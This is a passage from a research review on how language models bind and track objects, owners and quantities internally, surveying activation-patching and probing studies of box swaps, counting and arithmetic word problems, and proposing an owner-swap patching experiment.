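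One group of heads seems to select the position from which the model takes its answer. To test this, the researchers wrote a second text that listed Box S before Box R, so that the answer about R was in the first pair. They copied only these heads' attention pattern into the run on the original text. The score of "rabbit", the first object in the original, rose by 6.79. When the second text kept the order and changed only the objects, the copied pattern raised the score of the new object by only 0.26. The heads therefore pass on a position, and the model takes the word at that position from the original text.

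The model families differ in how these heads match the query at the current position with the keys at earlier ones. In Gemma2-9B, shifting the query from one pair's marker to another's redirected attention, and so did shifting the keys. When Oh and Demberg shifted both, attention returned roughly to where it started, as expected if the head works by matching the query with the keys.

In the Llama models, shifting the keys redirected attention, shifting the query did little, and shifting both didn't cancel the effect, so the keys seem to carry most of the marker there. But the evidence for a contrast between families comes largely from Gemma2-9B. Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern, but shifting its query had only about a tenth of the effect on attention.

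The main circuit experiments use a single swap, but a text can contain several. Suppose the text then swaps Box S with Box T, so that Box T contains the rabbit. To find the rabbit by remapping, the model has to apply the latest swap first, which takes 2 to 1, and then the earlier one, which takes 1 to 0. Applying them in the order of the text wrongly gives the sock. Remapping at the question can therefore avoid rewriting the state, but the model still has to work through dependent events in the right order.

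### Models trained on long chains of swaps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied such chains in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* and found that models combine events across layers. They fine-tuned small models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of up to 100 permutations of three or five items. A permutation is any reordering, and every permutation can be made from a series of two-item swaps. The model had to give the complete arrangement after every step.

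Many of the trained models used what the researchers call an associative algorithm. It relies on the fact that reorderings can be grouped freely as long as they stay in order:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

The model can therefore combine neighbouring pairs of permutations in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on. After layer l, the activation at step t holds the combined effect of the latest 2ˡ permutations, or all of them if there are fewer. Seven doublings cover 128 steps, which is enough for the whole sequence.

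Other models first computed whether the total number of two-item swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used a similar associative method to find the correct one among the rest. Models that learned the plain associative algorithm generally handled longer sequences better. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn this algorithm, Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the odd-or-even version, and GPT-2 models were split about evenly.

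The evidence comes from patching and probes. Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations for longer and longer stretches of the text. The stretch that no longer affected the final answer grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as pairwise combination predicts. They caution that this pattern is necessary for pairwise combination but doesn't prove that the model uses it. They found no sign that any model simulated the sequence one step at a time.

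Transformers have a good reason not to pass a running state from one token to the next. Each pass uses up a layer, because attention can read only what the previous layer produced. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses this argument to rule out such a solution in its two-layer transformers. Without writing out the steps, even Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, couldn't pass a count through 100 updates this way.

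### Why the results differ

Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because their texts contain the answer as a word and their operations name the object that goes in or out, so a model can find the answer without working out the intermediate state. A permutation such as 42315 specifies only which position moves where.

Whether a sentence names the objects can't be the whole explanation, because the swap sentences in Oh and Demberg's texts don't name them either, and the models still left the original pairs in place. But one swap needs only one remapping, so their task hardly required the models to combine anything. The length of the chain of swaps may therefore matter as much as the wording.

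Training is another likely cause. Li and colleagues trained their models on hundreds of thousands of sequences and scored them on the complete state after every event, in effect at every token. The models in the box experiments learned from ordinary text or instructions, which did not require them to give the contents of all seven boxes after each sentence. Fine-tuning a model on boxes with named objects, and requiring the full contents after every operation, would help separate the effect of training from that of naming.

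The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues looked for earlier states of the box in earlier layers. A model that used the associative algorithm wouldn't have them at the last token. Its early layers would hold the combined effect of the last few events, such as "first and third trade places", which is a change rather than a state. The probes in the box experiments could have missed this kind of combination. Both studies reject the idea that the model steps through the states in order.

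### From objects to amounts

If Mia has 20 marbles and gives away 5, she has 15. A tag that suppresses a word can't represent this change. If the model tags the 20 as removed, it avoids the old value but has no new one to replace it. If it tags the 5, it still answers 20, as if Mia had given nothing away.

The tag might still mark 5 as an amount to subtract, but a model would also need information about who lost the marbles. In "Mia gives Ben 5", a tag that ignores names would lead the model to subtract 5 from both children's totals, leaving Ben with 4 marbles instead of 14. CodeLlama carries the corresponding information at the box number but doesn't use it for removals, so the removal mechanism is the least promising of the three as an account of word problems.

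The mechanism for additions fits better. The model could link the 5 to Ben much as it links his original 9, retrieve both when the question names him, and add them only at the last token. CodeLlama's tendency to list either the original objects or the added ones suggests how this might fail. A model that retrieved only one of Ben's numbers would answer 9 or 5. Nobody seems to have checked whether the models that leave out some of a box's contents also leave out one of the numbers when asked for a count.

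Gathering events in parallel probably suits amounts better than objects, because gains and losses can be added in any order. If Mia has 20 marbles, gives Ben 5 and gets them back, 20 − 5 + 5 and 20 + 5 − 5 both give 20. But whether an object is in a box depends on whether it was last put in or taken out. CodeLlama's trouble with returned objects may therefore not carry over to amounts, to the extent that it comes from losing the order of events.

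In the test by Rezaee and colleagues, older models did better with numbered steps than with swaps. Memorised sums don't seem to explain the difference, since the researchers also tried large numbers. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) gives evidence from inside a small model trained on chains of additions and subtractions. The model mostly combined the numbers directly, without first working out the value of each variable, so the order of the statements made little difference.

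The one exception was when a variable was the number being subtracted. This doesn't arise in the marble story, because its events subtract stated amounts from a count. It would arise if the question were how many spaces are left in Mia's 40-marble tray. The calculation is then 40 − (20 − 5 + 2), but a model that chained the numbers with their original signs would get 40 + 20 − 5 + 2. To answer correctly, the model needs either the count itself or a way to reverse every sign.

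Amounts and swaps also differ in how hard they are to track in principle. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates to program variables by the mathematics behind them.

| Kind of update | Example | Nearest case in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4 | Mia has 20 marbles |
| Replace | x = 4, later x = 2 | Mia counts again and finds 12 |
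| Change by an amount | x = x + 5 | Ben buys 5 more |
| Exchange | x and y trade values | Mia and Ben swap all their marbles |

The third column is an analogy and not part of the benchmark. Under this scheme, a purchase is harder than a new value and easier than an exchange. The results for recent models fit only part of that ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well when values were set or replaced, even in very long sequences. With increments or exchanges, they fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The increments wrap around at a maximum, as hours do on a clock, and the sequences are far longer than any word problem. Still, the results suggest that evidence from replaced values is a poor guide to how even current models update amounts.

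### Running counts

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found evidence that models keep a running state for quantities, though the box experiments might suggest that models never keep one. Dai and Fan gave six open models a row of identical items and asked how many there were. A simple readout could recover the running count at each item.

In three of the six models, this count affected the answer. Shifting it by one in the middle layers, at every item from partway through the row onward, moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 on average. Changing the readable count only at the last token barely changed the answer. The researchers also replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with those from a row of a different length, then let the row continue. In gpt-oss-20b, the final answer followed the transplanted count exactly in 10 of 13 cases. The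 edit worked less often in Gemma-4-26B (9 of 20 cases) and gpt-oss-120b (7 of 18).

The same edit had a modest effect on objects. When Dai and Fan applied it in Gemma-4-26B to the last operation in a history of swaps, the reported locations shifted towards those of the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13% to 39% for a sham edit. This still suggests that a few positions near the end of a text can carry some of the state before the model reads the question. The probes that Tang and colleagues trained on the last layer of each operation sentence might not have found that state.

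Counting identical items is much simpler than tracking marbles. Every item adds one to a single total, and nobody owns anything. The count also equals the length of the row, which a model may track anyway. When Dai and Fan mixed in items that didn't count, they could read the number of relevant items and the total length separately, but the models gave the right number only 10% to 48% of the time. A marble story is more like the mixed row, since Ben's purchase mustn't affect Mia's total. A model would need a separate running count for each child, and there is no comparable evidence that any model keeps one.

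There is slight evidence that models track how many objects a box contains separately from which objects they are. When Tang and colleagues erased the signal that an added object was present, CodeLlama often named the wrong objects but usually still named the same number of them. These boxes held very few objects, so CodeLlama may simply tend to produce lists of a certain length.

### Swaps and shares of marbles

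The remapping for swaps could carry over almost unchanged to problems where people trade everything they have. If Mia and Ben swap all their marbles at the start, the model can answer a question about Mia by retrieving Ben's 9 from the text. Oh and Demberg's circuit would need no arithmetic for this, provided its links work as well for numbers as they do for rabbits and socks.

A swap in the middle of the story is harder. Suppose Mia starts with 20 marbles and Ben with 9. Mia gives Ben 5, they swap all their marbles, and then Ana gives Mia 2. Mia has 15 and Ben 14 before the swap, so Mia ends with 16. To calculate this at the end of the story, a model must add Ben's starting count, his gain before the swap and Mia's gain after it (9 + 5 + 2). A model that used only the sentences about Mia's own gains and losses would answer 17 (20 − 5 + 2). Remapping identifies whose earlier history to use,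 but the model must also split that history at the right event.

None of these mechanisms is enough when Mia gives away half her marbles. The text doesn't state how many marbles she gives, so a model can't retrieve the amount. It has to compute her count at the time of the gift or carry an equivalent formula to the end. Tests of this event would show more about running counts than another list of fixed gains and losses, because a model that only adds up signed numbers would fail them.

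## Experiments inside arithmetic: how numbers reach the calculation

To work out that Mia has 15 marbles left, a model has to find the 20 she started with and the 5 she gave away, bring them together and subtract. The box experiments cover only how a model finds the numbers. Studies of arithmetic cover the remaining steps, and most try to separate the components that move numbers from those that calculate.

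### Copying a value without calculating

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find how numbers reach the calculation in LLaMA-13B. Their texts give values to variables such as x and y and then ask for x + y. They expected a few components to copy the value of x to the final position, where the model would combine it with y. To find them, they searched all 1,640 of the model's attention heads and MLPs. An MLP, the other main component of a transformer layer, transforms the vector at one position without reading any other position.

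A patch that changes the answer could be carrying either the value of x or the finished result. Davies and colleagues set two requirements to distinguish these. Suppose x is 30 and y is 12, so the answer is 42. Copying the components that carry x from a text where x is 50 should change the answer to 62. Copying them from a text where the calculation is 30 − 12 should leave it at 42, because x is 30 in both texts. Components that carry the finished result would fail the second requirement, because they would change the answer to 18.

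The search found nine attention heads, in layers 11 to 19, and one MLP. The table shows how often the model's answer met each requirement.

| Components patched | New value, + and − | New operation, + and − | New value, × | New operation, + and × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten chosen by the first requirement only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten chosen by both requirements | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

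The multiplication columns are the best evidence for copying, because the search used only addition and subtraction, and we wouldn't expect components specialized for sums to work for products. With only the first requirement, the search picked ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, which probably write the finished result. One of them, in layer 27, is also in the final set, so that set may do more than copy. The scores count only the first digit of the answer.

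A variable name works a little like an owner, since only the text determines which number goes with it. But neither requirement involves swapping the values of x and y, so the experiment shows that the heads carry a value but not how they select the right one.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar division of labour in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Attention in the middle layers carries the numbers to the last token, and later MLPs at that token produce the result. To check this, they patched between sums with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries only the result should have no effect in this case. The late MLPs accounted for 40.2% of the measured effect of all MLPs when the results differed, and 4.4% when they matched.

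Stolfo and colleagues also tested questions in which Paul has two kinds of object and the model only has to output how many he has of one kind. The late MLPs mattered much less here, at 8.7%. In one layer, only 22% to 23% of the 400 most influential neurons for this task were also among the top 400 for arithmetic, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The overlap between sums written in digits and sums written in words was 50%. Retrieving a number and calculating with it therefore seem to rely on largely different neurons, at least in GPT-J. However, Paul owns everything in these questions, so the model can identify the right number by the kind of object, without tracking the owner.

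### The operation arrives before the numbers

A model that answers a word problem directly could fail because it misunderstood the story or because it got the arithmetic wrong. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested these separately by asking models either to write the expression that solves a problem or to evaluate a given expression. On GSM8K problems, without written steps, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models were better at writing expressions than at evaluating them. Written steps raised accuracy at evaluation by an average of 58.7 points in the four models compared, but by only 6.7 points when the models wrote expressions for stories with letters in place of numbers.

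This is a reason to be careful with direct answers, but it doesn't show that the models read the stories correctly. Without written steps, Llama-3 8B wrote the right expression with letters for only 45.7% of problems, and the largest Qwen model did so for 76.8%. On SVAMP, a set of one-step school problems, the smallest models did better on the sums than on the stories.

Cheng and colleagues generated 3,600 one- and two-step problems to study how the models work internally. In the one-step problems, information about the operation reached the last token of Llama-3 8B in layers 13 and 14, followed by the numbers in layers 15 and 16. The model began calculating the result at layer 18, mainly in its MLPs.

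The best evidence for this order comes from copying activations from a story that needs 5 + 3 into one that needs 11 − 7. Copying at layers 13 and 14 made the answer 18 more likely, which is the first story's addition applied to the second story's numbers (11 + 7). From layer 15, the probability of 18 fell and that of 8, the first story's answer, kept rising, so the copied activations now carried the numbers too. Copying from a story that used letters instead of numbers and needed x − y also pushed a 5 + 3 problem towards 2, the result of 5 − 3. Whether the two stories had similar wording made almost no difference.

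Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the two-step problems, so its results cover only single-step problems. Cheng and colleagues found a similar order in two Qwen models, where they also ran some of the tests on two-step problems.

The printed templates name at most one person, which limits what they can show about ownership. The model adds when that person gets apples and subtracts when they give some away, so it never has to use the owner to choose the operation. In the marble story, the same gift is −5 for Mia and +5 for Ben, so a model has to use the owner to make that choice before it fetches any numbers.

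### Calculation at the last token

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how little communication between tokens a model needs to do a sum such as 42 + 20 − 15. In Llama-3-8B, up to layer 14, they replaced each token's activation with its average over many sums that had the same token in the same position, which removes information about the other numbers. In layers 15 and 16, they let only the last token receive information from the others. From layer 17 on, the rest of the calculation had to take place at the last token, without further input from the others.

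For sums of the form A + B + C, this stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. No other token could have added A and B in advance, so the model doesn't need a stored intermediate sum. After the researchers removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two reading layers, accuracy was still 95.5%. Three of the important heads each attended to a different one of the three numbers.

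These are the same two layers in which Cheng and colleagues saw numbers arrive. But the stripped-down model fails completely on word problems.

| Text, with A and B standing for numbers | Full model | Share kept by stripped-down model |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of A and B | 100% | 100% |
| What you get if you add A to B | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| John has A cookies and Jane has B, asked for the total | 99.8% | 0.5% |
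| John has A cookies and gives Jane B, asked for John's count | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| Python code that sets a = A and b = B and prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs extra components to understand the language or code in such texts. Ownership may be part of the reason. In the texts that work, the numbers are part of the instruction to add, while in those that fail, at least one number is first assigned to a person or a variable, and the model has to return to it later. This is only a pattern across a few templates, which also differ in other ways. If the averages for these texts varied only the numbers, as they did for the bare sums, the names stayed available throughout, so a missing name can't be the cause. The failure does show that letting the last token take in information from earlier tokens in only two layers isn't enough for a story about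 John and Jane.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looked for stored intermediate results in an unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B. The problems define a as a number k plus or minus b, then define b as the sum or difference of two digits, and ask for a. In every layer, Merin replaced the activations at all five positions between the equation for b and the position just before the answer with those from a problem with a different b. If the model had stored b by itself at any of these positions, the answer should have changed to match the new b. It did in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced one of the original digits instead. In another version, where k was the same in both problems, the replacement produced the other problem's answer about 8% of the time. Some of the answer may therefore form slightly early, mostly at the equals sign just before it.

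Merin also tested real word problems on Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs the same layers up to four times. In one, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more, then uses 13. Replacing the whole activation at the end of the second sentence didn't change the answer, so the running total of 60 doesn't seem to pass through that position. This fits the box experiments, in which models gather events once they reach the question. But the model could still store a running total at another position, and because only Maya has stickers, the problem doesn't test how the model keeps different people's amounts apart.

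### Four stages in a 70-billion-parameter model

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how models solve full school problems. It mainly uses Llama-3.3-70B and GSM-Symbolic, the collection of school problems with changed names and numbers.

In one example from Qu and Gomes, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. They propose that the model first strips away details such as Janet and the ducks, then plans the operations, (x − y − z) × u, then puts in the numbers to get (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and finally calculates 18. The table gives the layer that marks each stage in three models.

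| Stage | Llama-3.3-70B, 80 layers | Gemma-2-9B, 42 layers | Qwen-2.5-14B, 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction: drop story details | 22 | 11 | 23 |
| Operation planning: choose the operations | 36 | 27 | 31 |
| Operand binding: put in the numbers | 40 | 32 | 37 |
| Computation: work out the result | 80 | 42 | 48 |

They found these boundaries by comparing activations at the position just before the answer. At layers 22 and 36 in Llama, activations became less similar between problems from different templates but stayed as similar as before between problems from the same template, which differ only in names and numbers. At layer 40, activations diverged even between problems from the same template, as expected if information about the numbers had just reached that position.

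Probes at the same position show what changes at three of the four boundaries. The score of the probe for words such as "Janet" and "ducks" fell from 0.78 to 0.53 at layer 22 (chance is about 0.5) and stayed there, while operators became easier to read. The score for the numbers in the calculation jumped from chance to 0.77 at layer 40. The final answer was unreadable at layer 40, but its probe reached 0.93 by layer 80. There was no suitable probe for the plan, because one calculation can be written in many equivalent ways.

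These results come only from correct direct answers. Llama got 24% of the problems right that way, compared with 95% when it wrote out the steps, so the probes cover the problems that were easiest for it.

### Patching the plan and the numbers

To test for a plan at layer 36, Qu and Gomes paired each problem with a version that needs one more operation and padded the shorter problem to the same length. They replaced the activations at every word of the longer problem with those from the shorter one, then let the model write out its steps and answer. A score of 1 means the patch moved the probability of the longer problem's answer all the way to its level in the shorter problem.

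The score was 1.00 before layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 36. Replacing the question has less effect once the model has extracted the operations from it, so the drop suggests that the model does this between those layers.

In a second test, the researchers paired the longer problem with a written solution that left out the extra step. They then replaced a single activation at the end of that solution with one from the shorter problem, for which the solution was complete. At layer 30, this barely made the model more ready to give its final answer (0.08). At layer 36, the effect was strong (0.88), as if the model now treated the solution as complete.

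To test the numbers, they paired problems from the same template. Replacing the activations across the whole question scored 0.62 at layer 39 and 0.26 at layer 40. In direct answers, when they replaced only the activation just before the answer, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.48 between the same layers. Patching only the attention output at that position scored 0.32 at layer 40 and nothing right after it, while patching the MLP outputs had little effect until later layers. Attention therefore seems to bring in the numbers within a few layers, much as in the smaller Llama.

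The separation between plan and numbers is convincing because the same kind of patch loses its effect at different layers, depending on what differs between the problems. It's less clear that the first stage discards the story, since that evidence comes from probes at one position.

### Where ownership could be resolved

Qu and Gomes use "operand binding" to mean putting 20, 5 and 2 into a planned calculation, x − y + z. The name is confusing here because binding in the earlier experiments is a different step, linking 20 to Mia and 9 to Ben. The model must have used that link by the time it puts 20 in the calculation and leaves 9 out.

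Yet names become unreadable at the answer position by layer 22, and the numbers don't arrive there until layer 40. How does the model select which numbers to fetch if it no longer has the name?

The model may have linked the name to the number elsewhere. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that models gather information about a group of linked entities at the last entity in the group, which in "Mia has 20" would be the number. The model could also use the name in the question to select the right numbers, then only gather them at the answer position. Or the answer position might hold a pointer such as "first person". That would be enough for the model, but a probe trained to detect the word "Mia" would miss it.

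The evidence from the name probes is also incomplete. When Qu and Gomes repeated the test on SVAMP, they separated decorative names and objects from those attached to a number. They report that the decorative ones became unreadable at layer 22, but give no such result for the others, which the model needs to track ownership. In a different test, just before the model began writing out its steps, the name probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.68 at layer 22 and rose again at layer 40, presumably because the model was about to write the names. In questions about family relations, where the answer is a name, the names needed along the way started to become readable at layer 39. So whether a name is readable seems to depend on whether the next output needs it.

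More generally, a probe at one position can't establish where a model resolves ownership. Merin shows that it can fail in both directions. In four models, a digit from the question was still present at the last token of the prompt. Probes could read the digit 79% to 97% of the time when Merin compared prompts that differed only in that digit, but an ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, read it 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

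The opposite happened when Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country that a given city is in. From layer 12 on, a readout at the last token identified the country at least 92% of the time, but replacing that entire activation did not change the answer in any layer up to 20. The model was instead using the country information at the position of the city's name. So "Mia" might be present at the answer position even if a readout misses it, and might not affect the answer even if a readout finds it.

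### Why irrelevant clauses cause errors

Qu and Gomes used the same stages to study what goes wrong when a problem contains an irrelevant clause. They compared distracting clauses with neutral filler that mentions the same numbers, whereas GSM-IC compares different kinds of distractor. When Llama wrote out its steps, its accuracy was 95.0% on the original problems, 89.8% with filler and 78.0% with the distracting clauses.

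Qu and Gomes took problems that Llama solved with filler but not with the distracting clause. In the version with the distracting clause, they replaced the activations across the question with those from the filler version. Doing this before layer 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but at layer 36 the restoration score was only 0.10. The model plans its operations between these layers, before the numbers arrive at layer 40. Qu and Gomes conclude that an irrelevant clause corrupts the choice of operations, not operand binding.

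The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible for the distraction. In Llama's written solutions, they found the sentence where it first used the irrelevant number, and measured how much each head raised or lowered the score of that sentence's first word by attending to the irrelevant clause. Between layers 23 and 36, 163 heads raised the score and 134 lowered it. The researchers either removed these heads on problems Llama normally solves, or doubled their output on problems where the clause had misled it.

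| Heads | Accuracy after removal, from 100% | Accuracy after doubling, from 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 134 that push against the distraction | 47% | 51% |
| 163 that push towards it | 6% | 33% |
| All 297 | 2% | 45% |
| 135 random heads from other layers | 98% | 19% |
| 297 random heads from other layers | 98% | Not reported |

Doubling the heads that counteract the distraction repaired about half the errors, but doubling random heads repaired 19%, so the effect specific to these heads is about 32 percentage points. Doubling heads that push towards the distraction also helped, which is unexpected if they cause the errors. Qu and Gomes point out that doubling a head changes everything it does, not only its response to the distracting clause. The repairs were weaker in the other two models, where the best set of heads fixed 37% of errors in Gemma, against 22% for random heads, and 26% in Qwen, against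 21%.

I think the controls leave a larger gap. All the random heads came from outside layers 23 to 36, so they can't show whether these particular heads matter more than others in the same layers. Removing any 297 heads there might do a lot of damage. An analysis of the errors partly addresses this. Two people who didn't know which heads had been removed classified 60 failed solutions for each condition. They agreed that the solution used a wrong operation or left one out in 91% of the failures when the planning heads were removed, and in 10% when random heads were removed.

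None of this rules out ownership errors, because some of them look like planning errors. If a model adds Ben's purchase to Mia's total, it calculates 20 − 5 + 4 + 2 and answers 21. The four-stage scheme counts the extra operation as a planning error, even though it comes from confusing who bought the marbles. If the model instead starts from Ben's 9, it calculates 9 − 5 + 2, which has the right operations but a wrong number and would count as an operand error. An irrelevant clause about another person's purchase makes the first kind of error more likely.

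Changing the order of words seems to cause a different problem. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged phrases within the sentences of school problems in Hindi and Malayalam, which both allow fairly free word order. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from about 76% to 62% in each language. Another model classified the Hindi errors, and the most common type was a mismatch between entities and quantities. Restoring the activations of phrases that combine an entity with a quantity corrected more answers than restoring those of any other type of word.

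This comes closest to internal evidence of ownership errors in word problems, but it is still indirect. Such a phrase may pair a number with a thing rather than with its owner, and it includes the number itself. The comparison of repaired answers also doesn't adjust for how many words each category covers.

### Proposal: exchange only the owners

We found no experiment in our searches that swaps the owners in a word problem while keeping the numbers and operations fixed. The design below is a proposal, and its outcomes are predictions.

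In story A, Mia has 20 marbles and Ben has 50. Mia buys 4 more and Ben buys 17 more. The question is "How many marbles does Mia have?" Story B swaps the two names everywhere except in the question. The answer is 24 in story A and 67 in story B, and each requires one addition. *Slot Machines* describes a similar swap with lists of characters and their traits, but without arithmetic.

An experimenter would save activations from story B and copy some of them into story A. The numbers are far enough apart that the experimenter could tell from the answer which links moved.

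| Answer to story A after the patch | What the patch changed |
|---|---|
| 24 | Nothing |
| 54 (50 + 4) | Whose starting count the model uses |
| 37 (20 + 17) | Whose purchase the model uses |
| 67 (50 + 17) | Both |

The activations at the four numbers are good ones to copy first. The numbers are the same words in the same places in both stories, so their activations can differ only because of the names. If copying them changes the answer to 67, the model has stored something about each owner at the number. If the answer stays at 24, these activations may encode only the order of the numbers, which is also the same in both stories. The next test would then be to copy the activation at the name in the question, which might encode "first person" in story A and "second person" in story B.

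For patches just before the answer, story B also needs different numbers, because copying a finished 67 from it would otherwise look the same as copying a pointer to the second person. In the new story B, Ben could have 30 and buy 6, while Mia has 70 and buys 11. An answer of 81 would then mean that the patch copied story B's numbers or its result. An answer of 67 would mean that it copied only the choice of owner, which the model then applied to story A's numbers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the four-stage account suggests an answer of 81 for patches from about layer 40 onward. If patches at earlier layers gave 67, the answer position would be holding a pointer to the owner after the name itself had become unreadable.

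A follow-up could reverse a gift, from "Mia gives Ben 5" to "Ben gives Mia 5". This changes the operation as well as the owner, so it needs a separate test. That test would show whether the model has determined who gave the marbles by the time it plans the operations, at around layer 36.

The patches would need controls. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) lists three that suit this design: copying a story's own activations back into it, copying activations from an unrelated story, and patching an unrelated stretch of text of the same length. *Context Is King* (2026) adds a fourth, inserting the activation one token away from its correct position. In its experiments on ordered lists, this misplaced patch still changed the answer in roughly the first fifth of the layers, but by nearly halfway through the model only the correct position worked. A result from the earliest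 layers of the marble test could therefore reflect little more than a changed word.
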